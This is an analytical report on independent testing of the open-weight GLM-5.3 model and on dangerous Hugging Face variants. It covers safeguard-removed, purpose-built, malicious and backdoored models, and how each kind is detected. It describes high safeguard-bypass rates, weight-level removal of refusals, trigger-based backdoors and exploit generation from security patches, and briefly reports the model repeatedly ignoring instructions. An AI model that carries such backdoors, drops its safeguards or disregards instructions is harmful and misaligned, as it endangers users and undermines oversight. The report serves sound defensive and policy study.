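### GLM-5.3 from announcement to the Firefox report

GLM-5.3 has the best-documented sequence of outside tests of any recent open-weight model. The tests followed an unusually clear warning from the model's own developer.

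On 14 August 2026, Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 to paying users but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company also said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 software security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably speed up attacks.

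Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 further, so by the usual definition GLM-5.3 is a variant of GLM-5.2. Yet CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, then four weeks old, was a poor guide to GLM-5.3. A worst-case test that included training GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks might have given some warning of what Z.ai was about to achieve, though few outsiders could have matched Z.ai's training.

On 26 August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash while still holding back the larger model. Flash had already been available on some services under the name Ox Alpha, without Z.ai acknowledging it, so anyone who tested it in those weeks would not have known whose model it was. By about 11 September, people had downloaded Flash 761,400 times.

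Z.ai published the full weights on 4 September, three weeks after the announcement rather than the planned two. Interconnects recorded 410,100 downloads in roughly the first week, 3.39 times its benchmark for a model of that age. Few of those downloads can have come from people running the model at home, because it has 753 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware. Modified versions appeared online within days, according to Vonk.

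On 17 September, CAISI said GLM-5.3 was more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model released so far, and put it about four months behind the best American models. If downloads had continued at the first week's rate, they would have reached about 760,000 by then.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, did so in 56. A gap of six could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show which model is better. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved four and Mythos Preview six, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none.

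Anthropic also tested the safeguards in a simulated setting. Simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and the model complied in all 50 trials where Anthropic had removed the safeguards from its weights. On a different set of clearly harmful requests, the altered model refused 2 to 12 per cent, down from more than 90 per cent, and it did no worse than before on science questions.

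Removing the safeguards made this a worst-case test of the lighter kind. GLM-5.3 is therefore an exception to the empty worst-case column in the coverage table, and the only one of the table's twelve releases known to have had such a test from someone unaffiliated with its developer. Anthropic competes with that developer, but CAISI doesn't, and CAISI's results also show a very capable model, though one further behind the leading American models than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

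Anthropic's 12 per cent and CAISI's 61.1 per cent come from the same benchmark and don't contradict each other. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic averaged over all attempts and counted only complete exploits. Someone who saw only one of the numbers could badly misjudge how often an attack would succeed.

On 16 October, Epoch AI published its estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap, according to the dated list in its *Open-weight models*. This is wider than CAISI's four months, and the two organisations combine different tasks.

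On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could attack versions of Firefox that people were using. Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes in the source code before delivering them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry call this delay the patch gap in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox versions, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a malicious page.

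The six Firefox versions were all those current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). For those 40 days, anyone with the hardware could have had a model capable of attacking the latest Firefox. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the vulnerability before publishing, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 had been spent, according to the Russian news report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026).

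On the same day, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported results from the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, reporting that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

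The next table sets these results against the six-week illustration of attention.

| Result | Days after weights | Attention left, if it decays exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on hacking ability | 13 | 73% |
| Anthropic on hacking ability and safeguards | 25 | 55% |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 42 | 37% |
| Epoch AI on Firefox | 55 | 27% |
| Irregular on multi-stage attacks | 55 | 27% |
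| Japan's AI Safety Institute on attack code | 56 | 26% |

The broad scores came first, and the most concrete demonstration of harm was among the last results to arrive. A company deciding in the first week of September whether to adopt GLM-5.3 would have found little about its hacking ability beyond Z.ai's own figures. By November it could have read results from five organisations, all mainly about hacking. As far as these reports show, none of the five tested biological knowledge, so the company would still have been waiting for independent results on that danger.

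The Firefox result was arguably the most useful of the six, even though it was published after 55 days. Mozilla received it before the public did and could repair the browser, so the result helped before it was published. Publishing sooner would have reduced the measured delay but exposed Firefox users to an unrepaired flaw. Ideally, a measure of delay would record when someone who could act received the result, but outsiders can usually see only when it became public.

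### Whether automated evaluation shortens the wait

Part of the testing is now automatic. ExploitBench contains 41 repaired flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a program checks how far a model gets in exploiting each one. According to Anthropic, the program can verify 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. No expert has to judge from the model's answers whether an attack would have worked. CAISI and its British counterpart have both used this benchmark, as have Anthropic and Z.ai, which is one reason they could report on new models within weeks.

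The two institutes published results on Kimi K3 seven days after Moonshot opened its service on 16 July, which they managed by asking a narrow question. They found that the model did not reach the top tier on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. But they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than the estimates for other models.

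Automation has probably shortened the wait for hacking scores, though the dates aren't enough to prove it. Too few of them are exact, and the institutes' growing experience and the urgency of the subject could also explain the faster results. There is less reason to think automation has shortened the wait for more in-depth testing.

Computing seems to account for only a small part of the delay in the cases with enough detail to judge. GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to develop each Firefox attack, so six attacks run one after another would have taken at most 12 days, yet the report appeared 55 days after the weights. Some of that delay was unavoidable because Firefox 158.0.1 didn't exist when Z.ai released the model. In Anthropic's experiment with GLM-5.3-Flash, the model ran for eight hours and needed 20 minutes of human attention, but the results were published 34 days after the release. People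 have to get a very large model running, choose what to test, check surprising results, warn the makers of affected software and write everything up.

Starting tests earlier could save more time than grading them faster. GLM-5.3 was available as a service for three weeks before Z.ai published the weights. If CAISI had begun on the day of the announcement and taken 13 days, its results would have been public on 27 August, eight days before the weights. Z.ai could then have read them before deciding whether to release the weights. Testing through a service has limits, as the institutes found with Kimi K3, and testers can't remove safeguards without the weights. But the service would often be enough for a basic measure of hacking ability.

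Automation also works much better for finding a danger than for ruling one out. The six successful attacks on Firefox cost about $6,000 in total, and each produced an exploit that a tester could run and confirm. The failed attempt on Chrome cost roughly 17 times as much and ended only because Epoch AI stopped trying. That failure doesn't show that Chrome is safe from GLM-5.3 with better tools, or from Z.ai's next model.

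## Which variants are dangerous, and how they are found

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models that their uploaders had tagged as having no safeguards, and anyone could find them with a search. People have found most other known dangerous uploads by reading filenames or scanning files, and only a few by running a model and checking its output. More evaluation would show which of the labelled variants are worth worrying about and find some that have no label. It would probably find few variants whose makers had deliberately hidden something in them.

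A variant is dangerous if it makes serious harm materially easier or hides harmful behaviour from its user. Four kinds of upload raise this concern:

- A safeguard-removed variant no longer refuses harmful requests, and its uploader usually advertises the fact.
- A purpose-built variant exists to do a particular harm, such as writing malicious software or making fake nude pictures of a real person.
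- A malicious repository contains files that attack the computer of whoever opens them. The model inside may be harmless, or there may be no working model at all.
- A backdoored variant behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that its maker chose, and then does something harmful.

### Safeguard-removed variants

The count of 6,500 comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about 0.2 per cent of the 2.96 million public models on the hub at the end of July. The count includes only models with particular tags, so it misses any that uploaders describe in other words.

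*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, from researchers at 10a Labs, used a wider search. It covered 55 terms, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. An AI model sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30 per cent as irrelevant. As of early March 2026, that left some datasets and 12,182 models: 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies of originals, and 547 merges. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the total could be too high or too low.

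The table compares these two counts with an older one. The shares are estimates, because the hub's exact size on each date is uncertain.

| Source | Models | Data up to | Search method | Share of hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stokel-Walker | over 6,500 | July 2026 | tags | 0.2% |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | 12,182 | March 2026 | keywords and known uploaders | 0.5% |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 11,598 | July 2025 | links to other models and datasets | 0.6% |

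*Consiglieres in the Shadow* uses a looser definition that counts any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had them. The most popular entry is an ordinary base model from Mistral with nearly 20 million downloads. The earlier estimate of 1.7 per cent is too high because it uses a hub total from June 2024, while the data run a year past that date. With the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues recorded in 2025, the share is about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, Larch's 1,000 variants would include about six without safeguards rather than 17, or somewhat more if language models lose their safeguards more often than other types.

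The number is growing quickly. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, when a program that automates the work became popular, and about 338 a month afterwards. Uploads, including copies, reached 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026. If they continued at that rate until the end of July, the total would have been 16,000 to 17,000, and searching by tags alone would have found about 40 per cent of them. That total ignores deletions, which can be substantial, as one account with 936 of the copies has since disappeared from the hub.

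Keyword searches also miss uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested simple keyword matching on 2,436 already classified models, half of them uncensored. Keyword matching found 74 per cent of the uncensored ones. Many of these were in the sample because of their "uncensored" tags, so the method would probably do worse on models whose makers label them less openly.

The researchers' own method found nearly 99 per cent in the same trial. Their software traced how models and datasets were related and treated descent from a model without safeguards, for example, as evidence that a variant had none either. It could flag a variant with an uninformative card, but only if the card named the base model or the training data.

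Few people have checked whether the labelled models really lack safeguards. The same researchers gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 models they had classed as uncensored and 22 they had not. The uncensored models complied 69 per cent of the time on average, and the others 23 per cent. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports a compliance rate of 74.1 per cent, but tested only 20 modified models. These two studies add 104 models to the roughly 130 variants with direct safety tests, and the combined total is only about 0.007 per cent of the models on the hub.

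Most safeguard-removed variants probably aren't dangerous in the sense used here. In the 10a Labs data, 41 per cent have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits home computers. A model that small may answer a question about explosives rather than refuse, but answer it badly. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) mentions hundreds of safeguard-removed variants of gpt-oss, but one good worst-case test of gpt-oss could cover all the variants that add no new knowledge.

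People can also have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. This was the ordinary release, not a variant with its safeguards removed, but the case shows why a defender might want such a variant.

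### Variants built for a harmful purpose

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a variant of GLM-5.3, a model that can build working browser exploits. The variant's uploader had explicitly marketed it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that similar variants were still available. The same uploader offered another GLM-5.3 variant without safeguards, which users could download after accepting conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. A different uploader advertised a GLM-5.3 variant as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by having it write ransomware.

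Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one variant and not the others. It is also unclear how the company found that variant, but nobody would have needed a test to identify it, because its purpose was in its name. Some of these variants come with more safety testing than most harmless ones. One uploader advertises that a GLM-5.3 variant refuses just 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. An independent tester could check that figure, but it would be more useful to test whether the variant is any better at hacking than GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. If it isn't, it poses no new danger.

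Journalists have found most of the known variants for making sexual images. In June 2026, the news site Transformer reported in *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* that one user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude pictures of well-known people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Each adapter changes an existing image model so that it can produce one person's likeness. The filenames identified the image model the adapters were for, which people mainly use for pornography.

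Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* had earlier found dozens of similar models of female celebrities. The models had explicit filenames, and the article said that finding them "was not difficult". In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported on a much larger collection, which users had moved to Hugging Face after another model-sharing site banned it. Those 5,000 models would have been about 0.3 per cent of the models on Hugging Face at the time, a larger share than models tagged as having no safeguards made up in July 2026.

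The tests in the coverage table measure hacking, biological knowledge and refusals in language models, so none of them could have detected these adapters. Detecting such adapters would require testing image models for this particular harm, not running the same tests on more models.

*Unmoderated by Design*, by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined Hugging Face's Spaces, where people can use a model in the browser without downloading it, and found almost no safeguards. According to *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents, seven of nine image-editing tools produced fake nude images without any attempt to get past a safeguard. Nine tools are too few to estimate how common the problem is. But a search for explicit filenames could easily have missed these image editors, so running them revealed something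 that their labels might not have.

The harmful purpose often lies in the software around a model rather than in its weights. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. It classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad ends. The hacking tools mostly ran on existing variants, and their makers made them malicious by adding instructions and connections to other programs. A chatbot for adults and a phishing tool may therefore use identical weights, and no test of those weights can distinguish them.

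### Malicious repositories

Some file formats can hold program code as well as a model's weights, and the code may run as soon as someone loads the model. An attacker can use this to steal passwords or take control of the machine. Hugging Face scans the files in public repositories for risky code, using its own software and a scanner from the security company Protect AI. These scanners don't need to prompt the model.

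Coverage is far higher here than for any other kind of danger. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. The hub had 2.43 million models at the end of 2025, and JFrog, which sells software security tools, counts 1.4 million added that year. This suggests that the hub had roughly 1.4 million models by April, so Protect AI had apparently scanned nearly all of them.

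The scans produced 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models, or 3.7 per cent of the repositories. Most of these models are probably not malicious. Protect AI flags anything that could run code when someone loads or uses the model, whatever its author intended, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless.

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts only models with working malicious code, such as code that steals passwords or gives an attacker remote control. It found 495 on Hugging Face in 2025. Compared with that year's new models, this is

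$$\frac{495}{1{,}400{,}000} \approx 0.035\%$$

or about one in 2,800. Protect AI's total is more than 100 times as large. The two companies scanned at different times and used different definitions, but the comparison suggests that perhaps one warning in 100 points to a real attack.

Scanners can also miss unsafe models. In an earlier study, Protect AI examined more than 400,000 models and found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's scans had not marked 1,347 of these (40 per cent) as unsafe. The figure is out of date, because the two companies began working together in October 2024, after the study, but it shows how much two scanners can disagree about the same files. Protect AI was promoting its own scanner, so it had an interest in the result.

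*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. The card included instructions to run a script, which on Windows downloaded software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer found the malicious code on 7 May 2026 and told Hugging Face, which removed the repository. A scan of the repository's files could not have included the stealing software, because it was stored elsewhere on the internet, where the attacker could replace it without changing the repository.

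By then the fake had become the top trending repository on the hub, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns that appeared automatically generated. A tester who chose models by popularity would have picked this one, but testing its answers would not have revealed the danger.

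HiddenLayer traced six more repositories with nearly identical malicious code to another account, which had uploaded them on 24 April. Their names suggested they were versions of popular models, and one was presented as an uncensored variant. Someone looking for a model without safeguards could have downloaded password-stealing malware instead.

The number of malicious uploads is a poor guide to the damage they do. In JFrog's comparison of attacks on npm, a library of JavaScript code, one campaign published about 80,000 packages and did no direct harm to users, while another published eight and leaked 83,000 passwords and other secrets. A single convincing imitation of a famous model could do more damage than the other 494 malicious models combined.

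### Backdoored variants

Suppose someone fine-tunes Larch into a programming assistant that writes sound code but adds a subtle security flaw whenever a request mentions a certain company. The variant would do well on ordinary tests, and its uploader would have no reason to label it. The company's programmers might use it for months without noticing the flaws.

Nobody knows how many such variants exist. Researchers have shown that they are possible, for instance in the papers by Egashira and colleagues on models that misbehave only after quantisation, but this doesn't show how often people make them in practice. Backdoors may be common despite the lack of known cases, because a good one would go unnoticed.

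Scanning can find one type of backdoor. Some file formats store the sequence of a model's calculations along with its weights, and an attacker can add an extra step that takes effect only when a trigger appears. Protect AI calls this an architectural backdoor. The company has extended its scanner's search for them from the ONNX format to others, including TensorFlow's, but doesn't say how many it has found. A backdoor in the weights themselves adds no extra step to find, and the file contains only numbers, as a harmless model's does.

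Testing behaviour is difficult for a different reason. If a fraction $q$ of prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen prompts sets it off is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test with 500 prompts has about a 0.05 per cent chance of finding it. A tester would need about three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance. Testers can improve their odds by guessing what an attacker would care about, such as the names of governments and large companies, but this covers only the triggers they think of.

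Model diffing, which compares a variant's activations with its base model's, looks more promising, at least for variants made by narrow fine-tuning. It would probably miss a backdoor the variant inherited from its base model.

### Harm traced to a particular variant

A victim's report would be the most direct evidence that a variant is dangerous, but victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to study after the July break-in. The company still didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one, according to 华 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* also lists the model as unknown.

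Six days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI's own models. These turned out to be closed models, though people could easily have blamed an open-weight variant. Without that later information, anyone counting incidents would have had to leave the model blank or guess.

Part of the reason, as the American public radio station WYSU (2026) points out, is that developers can't monitor models running on other people's computers. Security researchers can observe a little of this use from outside. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the company Censys, scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models in 130 countries. Nearly half hosted models that could run code or use other systems. Most machines ran the same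 few models. Such a scan shows where models are available but not what people do with them, and it misses laptops that accept no outside connections.

Investigators have had more success starting from products. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined 188 web-based AI applications and found that 52 used models without safeguards, often for sexual role-play but also for hacking. It also found 32 listings related to such models on three criminal forums. The study repeats reports that WormGPT, a service sold to criminals, ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model from EleutherAI. GPT-J is an original release, so a programme for testing variants would not have covered it.

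These findings link models to products that criminals could use or did buy, but none traces a particular person's injury to a named variant. The OECD entry doesn't either. It is based on an audit rather than a victim's complaint, and its summary names the hub but none of the nine tools. The lack of traced cases is only weak evidence that variants do little harm, because so few investigations could have identified one. It also means claims of widespread harm from particular variants rest mostly on what the models can do.

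### Why random testing finds so few

Suppose that ten of the hub's 3.27 million models are dangerous and unlabelled, and that outsiders test a random 0.1 per cent of all models, or 3,270. Suppose too that the test always recognises a dangerous model. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{10} \approx 1\%$$

Testers would need to test 6.7 per cent of the hub, or about 219,000 models, to have an even chance of finding at least one of the ten, and about 847,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. If the ten were backdoored variants and each test had only a 0.05 per cent chance of setting off the trigger, the chance of finding any with the original sample would fall to about one in 200,000.

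Choosing models carefully helps a great deal. If all ten dangerous variants were among the 44,000 models that account for nearly all downloads, and testers took their 3,270 from that group, they would have about a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one. But this works only if dangerous variants are popular, and a variant made to attack one hospital might be downloaded only once.

Labelled variants don't present this problem. A search for tags showing that a model's safeguards have been removed would return all 6,500 tagged models with almost no effort, while a random sample of 3,270 models would include about seven of them.

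A company as large as Hugging Face could probably afford a short test of most new uploads, although *Consiglieres in the Shadow* calls large-scale testing infeasible because installing a model takes at least ten minutes. At ten minutes each, installing every model on the hub would take one machine 62 years, but about 17 machines working around the clock could install the 2,500 new models uploaded each day. Running the tests would take more machines, and the largest models need far bigger ones.

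False alarms are a bigger difficulty. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is dangerous, and a test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it would correctly flag 0.225 models and wrongly flag 25. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Over a year, the test would catch 82 of the 91 dangerous uploads and raise more than 9,100 false alarms. If checking each alarm took an expert a full day, 25 experts would have to work every day of the year.

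Testing the flagged models a second time could help. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the false alarms to about 91 a year and still flag 74 of the dangerous models. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, the two tests' mistakes would probably overlap. For example, two sets of hacking questions might both flag the same legitimate security tool.

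False alarms matter less when they are easier to check. Protect AI's file scans seem to produce about as many false alarms for each real attack, but an expert can read the suspicious code and often see what it does. When a language model gives worrying answers, the expert has to decide whether the answers are correct, whether they go beyond what the base model would say, and whether anyone could use them.

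### What more evaluation would reveal

The table gives a judgement for each kind of upload. "Evaluation" here means running a model and examining its behaviour, not scanning its files.

| Kind | Known number | Usual route of discovery | What more evaluation would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard-removed variant | 6,500 to 12,000 | search of labels | which ones are capable, and whether the labels are true |
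| Purpose-built variant | about 5,000 image models of real people; no total for other uses | filenames and journalism | unlabelled ones, if the test covers the right harm |
| Malicious repository | 495 in 2025 | file scan | almost nothing |
| Backdoored variant | no count | none established for weights | little, without a comparison with the base model |

More evaluation would therefore reveal the most about unlabelled purpose-built variants, such as a fine-tune with a neutral name that is unusually good at writing malware. Testers could narrow the search by checking the training data uploaders list, or by comparing activations and examining only the variants whose activations have shifted in a worrying direction.

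Testing the labelled variants would take less work than it first appears, because two-thirds of the 12,182 models that 10a Labs found are compressed copies. Installing each of the 3,471 originals once, at ten minutes apiece, would take a single machine about 24 days. Testers could reduce the work further by starting with variants of the most capable base models. The GLM-5.3 variants would take much longer than ten minutes each, but carefully testing one of them would probably be more useful than testing a thousand small models.

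## Whether finding dangerous variants prevents harm

Finding a dangerous variant prevents harm most reliably when someone then fixes the weaknesses the model could exploit, or withholds weights that nobody has downloaded yet. Deleting the variant from a model hub probably stops some casual users, but copies often survive, and a skilled attacker can make another variant.

The argument that gaps in testing are dangerous has four premises:

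1. Some untested models are dangerous, as the uploads that journalists and security companies keep finding show.
2. Testing would reveal many of them, though it would seldom expose a deliberately hidden backdoor.
3. Someone would act on the results.
4. Acting would reduce harm.

If nobody acts, or if acting changes nothing, more testing adds knowledge without making anyone safer.

### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

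Hugging Face can remove almost any variant it considers dangerous. Its content policy forbids content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record of the policy's wording in May 2026, describes such content as "subject to immediate action". The company can also moderate material outside the listed categories case by case, according to ConductAtlas.

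The difficulty is the word "designed", because, as Stokel-Walker points out, someone who strips out a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for attacks. A version of Larch that never refuses might help a security analyst study malware or a criminal write it. Hugging Face can't tell a model's purpose from its weights, so it has to rely largely on the name and the model card.

This may explain some of the uneven enforcement. In October, Hugging Face removed a GLM-5.3 variant marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up. Enforcement is also uneven for sexual images. Transformer found dozens of celebrity deepfake models on Hugging Face and judged that all of them broke the platform's policy. AI Forensics found that only 3 per cent of the image tools it audited had any moderation (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026).

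Anyone could have found the explicitly named models by searching, so a lack of testing didn't delay action in those cases. Removing variants because of their names could also lead uploaders to choose blander names. Keyword searches, which find most of the known safeguard-removed variants, would then find fewer.

Testing could make enforcement more consistent. If a variant is much better at hacking than a copy of its base model with only the refusals removed, somebody has probably trained it for hacking, whatever it is called. If it is no better, its maker has probably only removed the refusals. Hugging Face could use that distinction to decide which variants to take down, although a legitimate security tool would also score well on hacking.

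Hugging Face's reporting system isn't well suited to the discovery of a dangerous variant. When a user reports a repository, the hub opens a public discussion about it, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This is in keeping with the company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which encourages users and uploaders to settle conflicts openly, with the company "intervening only when necessary". Public discussion works for a broken model or a licensing dispute, but a public report on an obscure variant that is unusually good at writing malware would draw attention to it, so the tester should contact the company privately.

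Gating is a milder option than removal, and one of the GLM-5.3 variants that remained in November was gated. But the uploader controls the gate and may admit everyone. Tse and colleagues argue that once weights are public, identity checks have to move to hubs and the companies that deploy models. For dangerous variants, Hugging Face would then have to check users itself.

Huang (2026), who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. NVIDIA expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI and let it hurt rivals.

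The answers to those competition questions could also affect safety. NVIDIA publishes its own models on the hub and would rule on complaints about its competitors' models. Huang has promised to support open-weight models from every developer, but that leaves open how strictly NVIDIA would moderate them. The company could certainly afford to do more. Checking 25 alarms a day, the number in the earlier example of testing every upload, would take about 40 full-time experts, including cover for weekends and holidays. At $200,000 each, they would cost $8 million a year, or less than 0.1% of the purchase price.

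### Copies elsewhere and warnings to defenders

Removing a repository from a hub doesn't remove the copies. The site that first hosted the 5,000 image models of real people banned them under pressure from payment processors, but 404 Media reports that it gave uploaders a short period before deleting the models. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, which is how the models reached Hugging Face. A ban without notice would have left less time for copying, but it would also have been harsher on people who had uploaded something harmless.

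Licence terms are no more reliable. Meta's open-weight models were allegedly put to Chinese military use although the licence prohibited it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on an original model don't reliably carry over when people upload derivatives.

Warning defenders can prevent harm without anyone having to track down copies of a model. After Epoch AI told Mozilla about GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, Mozilla fixed the browser. The fix protects updated browsers against those attacks from every copy of GLM-5.3, including variants that nobody has found. The testers only had to test the original release, and didn't need to know who had downloaded the model or how they had changed it.

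Finding dangerous variants works well for preventing harm to software because a vendor can fix a flaw and send the fix to everyone. Other harms are harder to repair. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, as Petropoulos and colleagues recommend, but they can't build a screening system within a few weeks of a test result. Someone whose face appears in a fake nude picture has no equivalent of a software fix, so removing the model and the pictures matters more.

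### Who has a legal duty for a variant

Under the EU's AI Act, most people who modify a general-purpose model don't take on the legal duties of its developer. Those duties fall on the model's "provider". *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the law firm CMS, explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means using more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

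Larch-Clinic is nowhere near that threshold. Suppose Larch's developer trained its eight billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, and the hospital fine-tuned all of them on 100 million tokens of medical notes. At six operations per weight per token, the hospital used this share of the original computing:

$$\frac{6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{8}}{6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{13}} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

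The hospital would need about 33,000 times as much computing to reach a third of what the developer used. If the hospital couldn't estimate the developer's total, a fixed threshold would apply instead. Freshfields, another law firm, puts this threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. Even the lower figure is about 7,000 times what the hospital used.

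The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger, because removing refusals takes very little compute. A lawyer could argue that a model's systemic risk has changed significantly if it used to refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests and now answers 95 per cent. But the Commission's FAQ ties the exceptional cases to the one-third compute threshold, so someone who removes a model's safeguards probably doesn't count as a provider. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

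Original developers have clearer duties. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the AI Act requires developers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. 高 adds in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that the Commission's AI Office can require a provider to withdraw a model, and that the public can report suspected breaches to it. Outside testers therefore have an official body to which they can report serious findings, though an order to withdraw an open-weight model wouldn't remove existing copies.

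The AI Office has begun to use these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If all 36 only tested models, in teams of three that each handled two a month, they could test 24 models a month. That would cover the 16 or so notable open-weight releases but not the thousands of new variants, and the unit also has to evaluate closed models.

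A separate EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual explicit content or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. AI Forensics had argued in July that a ban on "nudify" apps would miss tools that people can use directly on Hugging Face. It is too early to know whether regulators will apply the ban to those tools.

American rules cover variants even less. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks, according to Zhang, but a hobbyist who modifies a leading model probably has no duty under this law.

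The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in autumn 2026 are voluntary, and it isn't clear whether they cover open weights. Even if they do, they apply only to the companies that signed, not to an anonymous uploader or a Chinese developer that didn't take part. The main federal review programme is also voluntary and apparently excludes open-weight models.

Test results for an original release are therefore more likely to reach someone with a legal duty to respond than test results for a variant.

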